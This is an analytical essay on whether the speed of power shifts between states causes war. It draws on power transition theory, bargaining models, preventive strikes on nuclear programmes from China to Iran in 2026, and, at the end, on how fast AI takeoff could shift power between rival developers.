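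Whether Germany overtook Britain before the First World War depends on the measure of power. In Kugler and Organski's table of GNP shares, Germany is behind Britain in 1870 and ahead by 1913. If the ratio between their shares changed at a steady rate, Germany drew level in about 1889, 25 years before the war. But Britain still had the larger navy in 1914, so by Thompson's measure Germany never overtook it.

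The choice of measure also affects which explanation of the war is plausible. If Germany caught up with Britain in 1889, British governments had 25 years to get used to it, and Organski's worry that leaders have too little time to adjust doesn't explain much. If sea power is the right measure, the shift was recent and quick, since Germany began building a large battle fleet only at the end of the 1890s.

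DiCicco and Levy list the timing and initiation of wars among the weak points of power transition research. They see signs there of what Lakatos called degeneration, in which researchers adjust a theory to fit awkward facts without predicting anything new. Uncertainty about timing is a particular problem for the claim about speed, because researchers can't tell which years of a shift to measure unless they know whether the danger comes before or after one state overtakes the other.

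### Four transitions compared

Kugler and Organski's GNP shares can be used to compare how fast power shifted between pairs of countries. In 1870, Germany's share was 16.8% and Britain's was 19.3%, a capability ratio of 0.87. By 1913, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, a ratio of 1.19. The logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.31 over 43 years, which means the ratio grew by about 0.7% a year. The table gives the same calculation for three other pairs.

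| Rising state and declining state | Years | Capability ratio (GNP) | Speed | War between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and Britain | 1950–1970 | 0.47 to 1.79 | 6.7% a year | No |
| Germany and Britain | 1925–1938 | 0.97 to 1.28 | 2.2% a year | Yes, 1939 |
| United States and Britain | 1870–1913 | 1.02 to 2.52 | 2.1% a year | No |
| Germany and Britain | 1870–1913 | 0.87 to 1.19 | 0.7% a year | Yes, 1914 |

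The fastest of the four shifts was peaceful and the slowest ended in war. Japan gained on Britain faster than the challenger did in the fast example above (about 5.7% a year by this measure), while Germany before 1914 gained more slowly than the challenger in the slow example (about 1%). These cases are enough to reject the claims that a fast overtaking must lead to war and that a slow one is always safe.

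The four cases also fit the argument about exposure. Germany and Britain were at parity for the entire 43 years before the First World War. At a steady rate, Japan and Britain would have passed through parity in about 6 years, and the United States would have moved past parity by about 1878. But four cases are few, and the pairs differed in much more than speed.

Japan and Britain are the least informative pair. Both were allies of the United States, the dominant state, so their transition was not a contest for the top of the hierarchy. Japan had almost no means of attacking Britain and no obvious reason to, and Britain had nuclear weapons from 1952. Power transition theorists would not have expected a war however fast the shift was. Nuclear weapons also make war more destructive, which in the bargaining models makes much larger shifts tolerable. Lee leaves out the years after 1945 for a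 similar reason, and so omits two Cold War shifts, the American decline relative to the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1961 and the Soviet decline from 1970 to 1985. Neither shift led to war between the two countries.

The best-matched comparison is between the United States and Germany before 1914, because both caught up with a declining Britain in the same years and without nuclear weapons. The United States rose about three times as fast, but only Germany ended up at war with Britain. The usual explanation is that Germany was dissatisfied with the international order and the United States broadly was not. Distance mattered too. The two cases also weren't independent, because Britain had more reason to settle its disputes with the United States while it was worried about Germany.

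This suggests that dissatisfaction matters more than speed, but a dissatisfied state that rises quickly might still be more dangerous than one that rises slowly. To test that, we would have to compare dissatisfied challengers with each other, and the table has only two, both of them Germany. Germany rose three times as fast in one case as in the other but fought in both, so we can't tell from them how much the difference in speed mattered.

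The average speeds are uncertain. Lee counts Germany's gain on Britain from 1890 to 1914 as one of his shifts of at least 20% in about a decade, which is at least 1.8% a year, or two and a half times the figure in the table. Lee and the table use different dates and data, and neither choice is obviously correct. The interwar average is even less informative, because Germany's economy collapsed after 1929 and recovered quickly after 1933. If the ratio in 1933 was no higher than in 1925, the whole gain came in five years, at about 5.6% a year, which would make this apparently moderate case about as fast as the fast transition.

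GNP may also be the wrong measure if the danger comes from the commitment problem. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's combined GNP, Germany's chance against Britain rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year before 1914 and 0.5 points a year between 1925 and 1938. Both rates are far below the threshold of roughly 20 points in a single year. Either the commitment problem did not cause these wars, or governments were watching something that moved much faster than GNP, such as Germany's rearmament in the 1930s or the growth of Russia's army before 1914.

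The Russian case shows how much a test depends on which two states we compare. Lee lists Germany in 1914 both as a rising state that fought Britain and as a declining state that attacked Russia. A researcher who thinks the fear of Russia was decisive should compare the speed of Russia's rise with that of other shifts, and not use Anglo-German GNP. Lee also points out that Russia had declined relative to Germany in the 1870s and 1880s without starting a war.

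### When war causes the shift

All of this assumes that a shift in power comes first and war follows. War can also change power, and faster than growth usually does. The First World War and its aftermath reduced Germany's ratio to Britain from 1.19 in 1913 to 0.97 in 1925. That was about 1.7% a year, more than twice as fast as growth had changed the ratio over the previous 43 years.

Germany then regained the lost ground, and almost three-quarters of its gain on Britain between 1925 and 1938 only returned it to its 1913 position. The First World War produced both this quick recovery and many of the grievances that Hitler exploited. The speed of the recovery may therefore have contributed nothing to the Second World War, even though the 1930s, taken alone, show a moderately fast catch-up followed by a war.

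Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, finds that large yearly changes in relative capability are rare and that most of them follow the outbreak of a war. Averaging changes over several years can therefore make the effects of one war look like the cause of the next. If two states fight from 1915 to 1918 and clash again in 1920, a five-year average will show a fast shift just before the second clash, even though the first war caused the shift.

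Gibler also offers an explanation for the link between parity and conflict that doesn't involve shifts. States tend to become independent in regional groups, and neighbours that do so together develop at a similar pace, so they start out with similar capabilities and stay similar. New neighbours are also the states most likely to have unsettled borders. Parity and conflict would then appear together because both come from the way the states were founded. Gibler uses several indicators of the conditions in which states entered the international system, and controlling for any one of them removes the statistical link between parity and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also finds no link between parity and war in those years. He credits a colleague, Marc Hutchison, with pointing out that most wars are fought between unequal states and coalitions.

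His finding about yearly changes has less force against gradual transitions. The United States went from level with Britain to two and a half times its size without needing a dramatic year, because gaining 2.1% a year on Britain was enough. Two countries' relative size can barely move from one year to the next and still reverse within a generation.

The commitment problem also complicates the order of events. A declining state that attacks early may stop the shift it fears, so the data would contain little change before the war and a large change after it. Germany's war against Russia in 1914 might fit this description. Russian growth worried German planners, but the large change in the data would be Russia's collapse during the war, which moved power in the opposite direction. We would therefore expect Gibler's pattern if shifts don't cause wars, but we would also expect part of it if leaders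 fight to prevent shifts.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, attack the theory more broadly. They argue that power transitions are remarkably rare, have mostly been peaceful and result from wars more often than they cause them. They also argue that no state has been dominant in Organski's sense, meaning able to order the European or international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers for any extended period. They add that when rising and dominant powers did fight, neither side was mainly trying to defend or revise the international order.

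Two of their claims concern speed. One is that transitions rarely result from differences in economic growth. If they are right, few transitions fit the standard picture of a challenger catching up a few points a year, and the fastest ones in the record probably resulted from victory and defeat in war. Germany's rise began this way, when Prussia united the country through three wars between 1864 and 1871. The United States is an important counterexample, because it overtook Britain almost entirely through growth.

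Most transitions were peaceful, but this damages the theory less than it seems to. Kugler and Organski claim that war is more likely with an overtaking than without one, and half the overtakings in their own count were peaceful. Their claim can hold even if most overtakings were peaceful, as long as the cases without one were more peaceful still.

### How power transition scholars reply

Defenders of the theory usually reply to the peaceful cases that overtaking was never supposed to be enough for war without dissatisfaction. Lee's test ignores this condition, because he takes the theory to predict war whenever a rising state catches up. Dissatisfaction can account for his two peaceful cases at parity, Britain with the United States and Russia with Germany, but not for his six wars without parity, since under the theory a weaker state has little reason to fight and a much stronger state has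 little need to.

A defender of the theory could reply that five of those six belong to world wars that began elsewhere or included a pair of states at parity. This is a reasonable answer, but it applies the theory to whole wars instead of pairs of states, which leaves fewer cases to test. Researchers also have to measure dissatisfaction without looking at who fought, because otherwise they will count every state that rose peacefully as satisfied.

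Organski and Kugler were early to study reverse causation, in which war shifts power. "The Phoenix Factor", a chapter of *The War Ledger* (1980), estimates how major wars affect the power of the countries that fight them. The title refers to the recovery of defeated states, such as Germany between the wars. If defeated states recover quickly, some of the fastest catch-ups in the record will be recoveries from earlier wars, and researchers have to separate these from new rises before they can compare speeds.

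Lemke addressed the shortage of cases by looking beyond the great powers. His model includes several regional hierarchies, each with its own dominant state, and the conditions that make a global transition dangerous also apply to regional ones. DiCicco and Levy consider this progress because it leads to new predictions, and they judge the research programme as a whole to be generally progressive despite its problems with timing and causes.

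Gibler's objection is also strongest for the regional cases. Neighbours that became independent together are the most likely to have similar capabilities and unsettled borders, whether or not power is shifting between them. If their relative capabilities barely change, Lemke's approach adds many pairs near parity but few transitions, and even fewer fast ones.

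## Whether a fast shift can be negotiated or deterred

In most bargaining models of war, the two governments can only react to shifts in power. In practice, governments choose how much to arm and can negotiate over it. Chadefaux argues that a rising state can reassure its rival by giving up some of its future strength. Debs and Monteiro argue that a declining state can often deter its rival from arming. If these arguments are right, the speed of a shift alone will rarely explain a war.

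### Giving up future strength

In Chadefaux's model, two governments bargain over a territory and over resources, such as troops and ships, that determine who would win a war in the next period. He proves that they never fight if each knows everything relevant about the other, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

In the earlier one-year example, the declining state attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 70% to 45%. Fighting was worth 12 to it and waiting slightly less. If the rising state scraps enough weapons that the chance falls only to 50%, it could get 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 by fighting next year, which leaves the declining state up to 12 of the remaining 20. Together with this year's prize, that is worth 12.4 today, so the declining state no longer wants to attack. The rising state also gains, getting about 8 instead of the 4 it would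 get from a war.

An agreement to scrap warships doesn't need a court to enforce it, because scrapped ships can't fight even if the government later changes its mind. The rising state could build new ones, though, so the agreement protects its rival only for as long as rebuilding takes. Navies suit such agreements because fleets are slow and expensive to build and their crews need long training.

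Governments have often made bargains of this kind. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War, the United States, whose economy had overtaken Britain's, planned a navy "second to none". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 then limited the fleets of five powers, and the United States scrapped 15 completed ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other states put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. The authority could fine members but not physically stop them from cheating, so its main value for security was early warning.

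The Cuban missile crisis comes closest to a fast shift. The Soviet missiles would have strengthened Moscow's bargaining position as soon as they were operational, and the two governments settled the crisis by negotiating over the missiles themselves.

Chadefaux thinks there are many more such bargains than are recorded, because governments that foresee trouble often hold back without negotiating. This is plausible but hard to test, since unannounced restraint leaves little trace. The open bargains are also uncertain evidence. For example, Britain and the United States had tense relations in the 1920s, but nobody knows whether they would have fought without the treaty.

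### Why such bargains fail

Some sources of power can't be divided into small concessions. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon. A rising state that forgoes it may concede so much that it becomes the one facing a commitment problem, while any smaller concession may leave its rival ready to attack. Governments can partly avoid this dilemma by bargaining over how long a bomb would take to build. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, far below the 90% or so that a bomb needs.

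Other sources of power, such as training, morale and knowledge, can't change hands at all, and agreements to slow AI development would face the same difficulty. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such assets mostly add to the value of material ones, and a state can always give up more of those. Luxembourg, for example, has too few material assets for its technology ever to make it a rival to Russia.

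Economic growth is harder to negotiate over, because the same wealth makes a country both richer and stronger. China, for example, might be unwilling to grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbours. Fearon showed in a 1996 paper that war never occurs when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, but he assumed that both governments value the future equally. Chadefaux drops this assumption and finds that a patient declining state may fight an impatient rising one. The patient state wants a large concession now to protect its later position, and the impatient one won't concede that much for a peace whose benefits come later. He suggests that a declining autocracy and a rising democracy could be the most dangerous pair, if autocrats are more patient, but admits that nobody can observe governments' patience directly.

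A third state can also make a settlement harder to reach. Suppose B is rising against C and also has a territorial dispute with A. If B fights C, it has an even chance of winning. A's chance of beating B afterwards would be 30% if B won and 70% if B lost, or 50% on average. If B instead gives up enough to satisfy C, A's chance might be 65%. In Chadefaux's model, B then prefers to fight C unless the war would cost the two of them more than about 14% of what the disputed territory yields in a period. The model leaves out alliances, which could change the result.

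Domestic politics adds two more obstacles. Voters, officers or politicians may oppose giving up weapons or territory because of the prestige they bring. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi, whose signature on a follow-up naval treaty had angered the army and the right. A new leader may also abandon what the old one agreed, which is a separate commitment problem. The United States did this with the Iran agreement in 2018, although it was the stronger party.

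### Borrowing against future power

In the one-year example, the rising state could not buy peace because the most it could hand over at once was one year's prize, only 0.55 less than its rival required. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang let the rising state sell bonds to outside investors, pass the money to its rival and repay the loan from the larger share of the prize it will get later. It could easily repay a loan of 0.55 out of a future share worth 9.

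In the paper's own illustration, which has similar numbers, the yearly prize is 1, war costs half a year's prize, and the rising state expects an even chance of winning once power has shifted. Its future share is then worth about 9 today, so a model without credit counts only about a tenth of what it could offer. The paper assumes that the rising state repays its loans whenever it can. A government that defaults loses access to later loans, so a promise to repay lenders is easier to believe than a promise to a rival.

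Credit makes war less likely but doesn't rule it out, because interest makes borrowing expensive and the expected gain in power may never come. A certain 25-point fall in the declining state's chance of winning is the same expected shift as an even chance of a 50-point fall, but the rising state can borrow more against the certain one. In the certain case, it can secure 9 next year, and a lender who could earn 5% elsewhere will advance up to 8.6. In the uncertain case, it can secure 14 but only half the time, so the lender will advance at most 6.7 if the state can't repay otherwise. If the chance of the 50-point fall is one in ten, the limit is about 1.3.

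Krainin and colleagues conclude that, among shifts of the same expected size, improbable but extreme ones are the most dangerous. Their example is nuclear programmes, which are unlikely to succeed in any one year but would change a great deal if they did. This ranking differs from one based on speed. Lenders would finance steady growth more readily than other kinds of shift.

An earlier version of *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) predicts that war becomes more likely when interest rates are high, since borrowers may then prefer the risk of fighting to the price of a loan. American lending to Europe fell from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929, which the paper suggests may be linked to the growing danger of war in the 1930s. The published version supports the prediction with data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992. The evidence is indirect, because loans go into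 general budgets and it is hard to tell which ones helped to buy off a rival. The 1930s example is also hard to interpret, because the Depression changed much more than the price of credit.

Governments can borrow to arm as well. Slantchev (2012), in *Borrowed Power*, starts from the fact that states usually repay their debts after peace or victory but often repudiate them after defeat. A heavily indebted government therefore has to repay its loans in full if it settles but may escape them if it fights and loses. Slantchev finds that governments may borrow for arms even when doing so makes a peaceful settlement impossible. The effect of credit on the risk of war depends on whether the rising state uses the money to pay its rival or to arm.

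### Deterring the investment

Monteiro's web page *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (not Kim and Morrow's article of the same title) summarises the argument he and Debs made in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They accept that a large and rapid shift caused by economic growth would be enough to cause war, but they think such shifts are rare and that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make and which take time to increase its power.

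Suppose the rising state considers a weapons programme that would cut its rival's chance of winning from 70% to 20% next year, and the rival can see everything it does. The rival would get 12 by attacking now and at most 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.7 by waiting, so it would attack. The rising state would get 4 from that war, minus what it had spent on the unfinished programme. Without the programme it could have 4 in peace, because the rival has to offer the rising state at least what that state could win by fighting, so it doesn't start the programme.

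A programme that would lower the rival's chance by less than 22 points, Powell's threshold in this example, doesn't provoke an attack, and the two governments adjust their terms instead. So when investments are visible, governments avoid the dangerous ones and reach agreements over the rest. This would also help explain why large shifts are so rare in the statistical data, since deterrence would have prevented the ones that lead to war.

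If the rising state can hide its programme, it may try to finish before the declining state finds out, so the declining state has to act on suspicion. If the rising state isn't arming, peace is worth 16 to the declining state, which has to concede only 4. If the rising state is secretly arming, peace gives the declining state 0.8 this year and at most 6 of the 20 that remain next year, a total of about 6.5 in today's terms. Attacking is worth 12 in either case. The declining state does better to attack once it thinks a secret programme is more than 42% likely. If war costs each side 1 instead of 2, 21% is enough.

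If a government attacks at exactly these levels of suspicion and judges the odds correctly, 58% of its attacks in the first case and 79% in the second will hit a state that isn't arming. A government will attack on weaker evidence when the attack would be more effective or bring it fewer losses. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely governments are to launch one against a state that isn't arming.

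Speed matters here mainly because a faster programme is more likely to stay secret until it is finished. If each month of secret work carries a 5% chance of discovery, a five-year programme has about a 5% chance of staying secret to the end, and a one-year programme about 54%. A fast programme is therefore more tempting to start and harder to deter. But it also gives the rival less time to discover the work and attack, so the overall effect on the risk of war is unclear.

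Political Violence at a Glance applies the argument to a Chinese navy able to operate worldwide, which would take decades to build and be easy to see. The United States could therefore deter China from building it. Such deterrence would be difficult, because a threat to attack a nuclear-armed state for building ships is hard to believe. Before 1914, Britain could see Germany's fleet growing, but instead of attacking it, Britain built more ships of its own until Germany could see that the race was pointless.

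### How often governments attack nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the clearest source of sudden shifts and the best test of these arguments. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a government targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks happened during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies raided a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Fuhrmann finds only a handful of attacks outside ongoing wars.

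Governments have considered attacks more often than they have carried them out. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States, without success, to help it attack a South African plant. The United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme in 1994, until an agreement temporarily ended the crisis.

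Most nuclear weapons programmes were never attacked. Nine states have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and none suffered a preventive attack before acquiring them. Several were allies of the states best placed to attack them. Fuhrmann observes that nobody would have expected the United States to bomb British facilities in the early 1950s. Nuclear weapons mostly protect their owner against invasion, so a government that never meant to invade or threaten its neighbour loses little bargaining power when that neighbour acquires them.

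*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) tested which nuclear programmes become targets, using every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's programme. Past violent conflict between the two states made attacking or seriously considering it much more likely. The coefficient is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reproduced the estimate in 2020 with the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

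Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This is surprising because Fuhrmann's own case histories include governments that held back for these reasons. Part of the difference may be that the study grouped serious plans to attack with actual attacks, so a government that drew up a plan and dropped it because it feared the consequences counts the same as one that went ahead. Such a test can show why governments consider attacking, but it will tend to miss what stops them.

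The pattern fits power transition theory's emphasis on dissatisfaction better than an emphasis on speed. A first nuclear weapon suddenly increases the power of any state that builds one, but states have attacked only their enemies' programmes, and every state they struck was undemocratic.

### China in the 1960s

American officials knew about China's nuclear programme well before it produced a weapon. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy seriously considered using force against it, and the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States decided not to attack, in part because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. In late September 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that a test might come soon, and China tested its first bomb in October.

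The United States neither deterred China's visible nuclear programme nor went to war over it. Debs and Monteiro's argument can account for this if, as is likely, attacking would have harmed the United States more than the bomb did, so that its threat to attack wasn't credible. China's test was sudden, but its missiles couldn't reach the American mainland until the early 1980s, so power shifted between the two countries much more slowly than the date of the test suggests.

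China's first nuclear test, in 1964, didn't end the danger of a preventive attack. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969. A small new arsenal may frighten a rival more than a programme that hasn't yet produced a weapon, and still be small enough to destroy.

### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a research reactor near Baghdad. France had openly supplied it for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had it under safeguards. Iran had bombed it in 1980 but caused only minor damage. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said after the Israeli attack that Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs". Fuhrmann judges that Iraq wasn't on the verge of building any, so Israel was acting against a shift in power that was still some years away.

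Israel could see Iraq's Osirak reactor but couldn't be sure of its purpose, and this is the situation in which Debs and Monteiro expect war. The attack also took little force, because the programme centred on one building, and it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Scholars still argue over how much the raid achieved. By 1991 much of the programme was harder to see, and some facilities escaped American bombing partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. The raid may have taught Iraq to hide its programme, although a government at war with Iran had other reasons for secrecy.

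Debs and Monteiro's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the American intelligence estimate of October 2002, Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, or within a year if it obtained fissile material abroad. Iraq had no active nuclear programme, but Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States attacked because it couldn't be sure of this and Iraq couldn't prove it.

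Critics have questioned whether uncertainty explains the decision. A comment on Political Violence at a Glance quotes the political scientist David Lake, who objected that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people can be convinced by poor evidence, and Iraq still could not show them otherwise. The inspections are a bigger problem for the theory. The IAEA reported in early March 2003 that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States invaded two weeks later. If doubt about the programme had been decisive, better information should have delayed the war. Some officials had also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the 1990s, regardless of what weapons he was developing.

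### Iran since June 2025

Before the war of June 2025, inspectors could measure how close Iran was to a weapon better than in any of the other cases. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports the IAEA's calculation that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. With further enrichment, that could have been enough for up to ten weapons. Enrichment to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90%, so the last step could have been quick, although building a usable weapon would have taken longer. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March 2025 that they didn't believe Iran was building one. On the day Israel attacked, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have a weapon within months or a year.

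The two governments' estimates differed more on intentions than on material. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the attacks began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants in 12 days, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

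A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States and Israel also hit nuclear sites again during the war. Killing a head of state suggests aims beyond delaying a bomb, so this war is a less clear case of prevention than the first. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. The strikes seem to have slowed enrichment, at least at the sites outsiders can watch.

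They also ended most of the inspections. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refusing access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions are met and the war is permanently over. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but none of the bombed sites. The IAEA doesn't know where the 440 kilograms are, or the exact location of the Isfahan plant. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

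This makes a bargain of Chadefaux's kind much harder than it was in 2015, because Iran can't credibly give up a stockpile that nobody can count. Iran also has a reason to keep inspectors out during a war, since their findings would help an enemy choose targets. Gharibabadi has said the agency probably wanted access so that it could judge how well American weapons had worked. Libnanews rightly points out that a failure to verify is no evidence that Iran has diverted anything. In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, a rival that can't rule out a secret programme may attack without such evidence.

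## How the argument applies to fast and slow AI takeoff

Hidden weapons programmes frighten governments because they could change the balance of power in one step. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change that balance further and faster during a takeoff, the passage from systems near human ability to systems far beyond it. They disagree about whether the takeoff will be fast or slow and about which would be safer, and many of their arguments resemble those about rising states. But "speed" in the takeoff debate usually means how fast everyone progresses, while transition theorists mean how fast one rival gains on another.

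### Definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definitions of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later proposed a test based on economic output, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

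These definitions can classify the same events differently. If world output doubled in four years and then doubled again in a single year, Christiano would call the takeoff slow, while Bostrom would probably call it moderate. Even the first doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy grows today. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

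All three definitions describe the technology or the world as a whole. A takeoff could be fast by any of them without shifting power between two rivals, if they stayed level with each other.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in power

Suppose two developers follow the same path of progress and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same lead is six doublings, which makes the leader 64 times as capable. The table adds two cases in between. The last column shows how long a lead would make the leader 1.4 times as capable in each case.

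| Time for capability to double | Capability ratio with a six-month lead | Follower's share of the combined capability | Lead in time if the ratio stays at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 41% | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 26% | 2 months |
| 2 months | 8 | 11% | 1 month |
| 1 month | 64 | 1.5% | 2 weeks |

If AI capabilities go from doubling every year to doubling every month while the follower stays six months behind, power shifts heavily toward the leader even though the time gap hasn't grown. The shift happens only while progress is accelerating. If progress later levels off, the follower reaches the same plateau six months after the leader, and the leader's advantage disappears. One takeoff could therefore produce two fast power shifts in opposite directions.

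The preventive war argument fits this case better than power transition theory does, because the rising state is already ahead and moves away from parity. If each side's chance of winning a war equalled its share of the combined capability, as in the earlier growth examples, the follower's chance would fall by about 40 percentage points. That rule is very crude here, since nobody knows how much military power a system 64 times as capable would provide.

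### Time to adapt and copy

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He argues that somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version of the most powerful AI first, and that its effects on growth and military capabilities would be almost as large. In another post, *arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the disagreement is about what happens before powerful AI arrives. He imagines strategies playing out in a world that weaker systems have already transformed. He writes that believers in a fast takeoff imagine a world much like that of 2018 in which someone is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals.

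If Christiano is right, governments will have seen many smaller jumps before the largest one. They can copy what works, buy or build their own systems, and renegotiate as their positions change. Organski made this point about time to adjust, and the bargaining models give it some support. With the values from the earlier one-year example, where war costs each side two years' worth of the prize, the follower could tolerate a fall of about 24 points in one year. Lasting peace is impossible if the 40-point fall in the table takes four years or less. If it takes five years, a settlement is only just possible, and only if the leader can hand over the entire prize in the meantime.

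A gradual takeoff also leaves governments unsure of each other for longer than quick, visible progress would. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is the main danger. She thinks governments will struggle to judge their rivals' capabilities and red lines before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

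Kreps's argument closely resembles Alsharabati's case against slow transitions, so it too fails if a faster pace raises the monthly risk of war by more than it shortens the transition. She deals with this by assuming that governments can observe benchmark results, training scale and similar signals, and that AGI will then help leaders forecast how rivals will react. Both assumptions are doubtful. The collection's editors point out that competitive pressure may make transparency less likely. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that even a superintelligent system could not predict whether a particular crisis will end in war, because the outcome depends on too many things that nobody can observe.

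Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous in itself because competitors cut corners. He notes that the leading companies' own policies allow them to relax safeguards if others do, and that outside testers now get days or weeks with a model, whereas a company might once have held it back for months. He also expects a government to feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. He and Kreps disagree partly because their forecasts differ. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his forecast is right, the ambiguous period is already short, and shortening it further would gain little.

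### Hoarding in a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff might still let one side win outright. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimates that a country in that era would have needed a technological lead of about 30 years to conquer everybody else. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

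Kokotajlo explains how a project could build such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use public discoveries, but each also keeps some of its own secret. The project with the most secret discoveries progresses fastest, so the stock of ideas that only it can use keeps growing. He doubts that leaks and espionage will speed up as much as research, because people and institutions will work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could reach a decisive advantage in this kind of takeoff.

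His illustration is weaker than his general argument. He imagines a one-year lead that shrinks to six months midway through the takeoff, and says it would then be equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast to reach his 30-year mark.

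Kokotajlo found a more serious flaw himself in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he admits that he confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. If each project discovers 100 ideas a year, a leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead. If every project starts to discover 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 put the leader less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

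He compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time gap stays at three seconds, as in the second column of the table. If 90% of a project's progress comes from public research, though, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks dramatically, much as in the last column.

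The danger of a gradual takeoff therefore depends on how concentrated and secret the research is. If most of it is public or easy to copy, acceleration helps the follower and little power shifts. If a few organisations produce most of it in secret, a lag of a few months can become an enormous gap in power. Kokotajlo guesses that one company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He remains uneasy about his corrected model, since rapid takeovers have happened many times in history.

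### Whether a rival would attack first

A government that sees its rival's jump coming faces the same choice as the declining state in Powell's model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect it to act before the jump. They describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states use preventive sabotage against any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to make such a bid.

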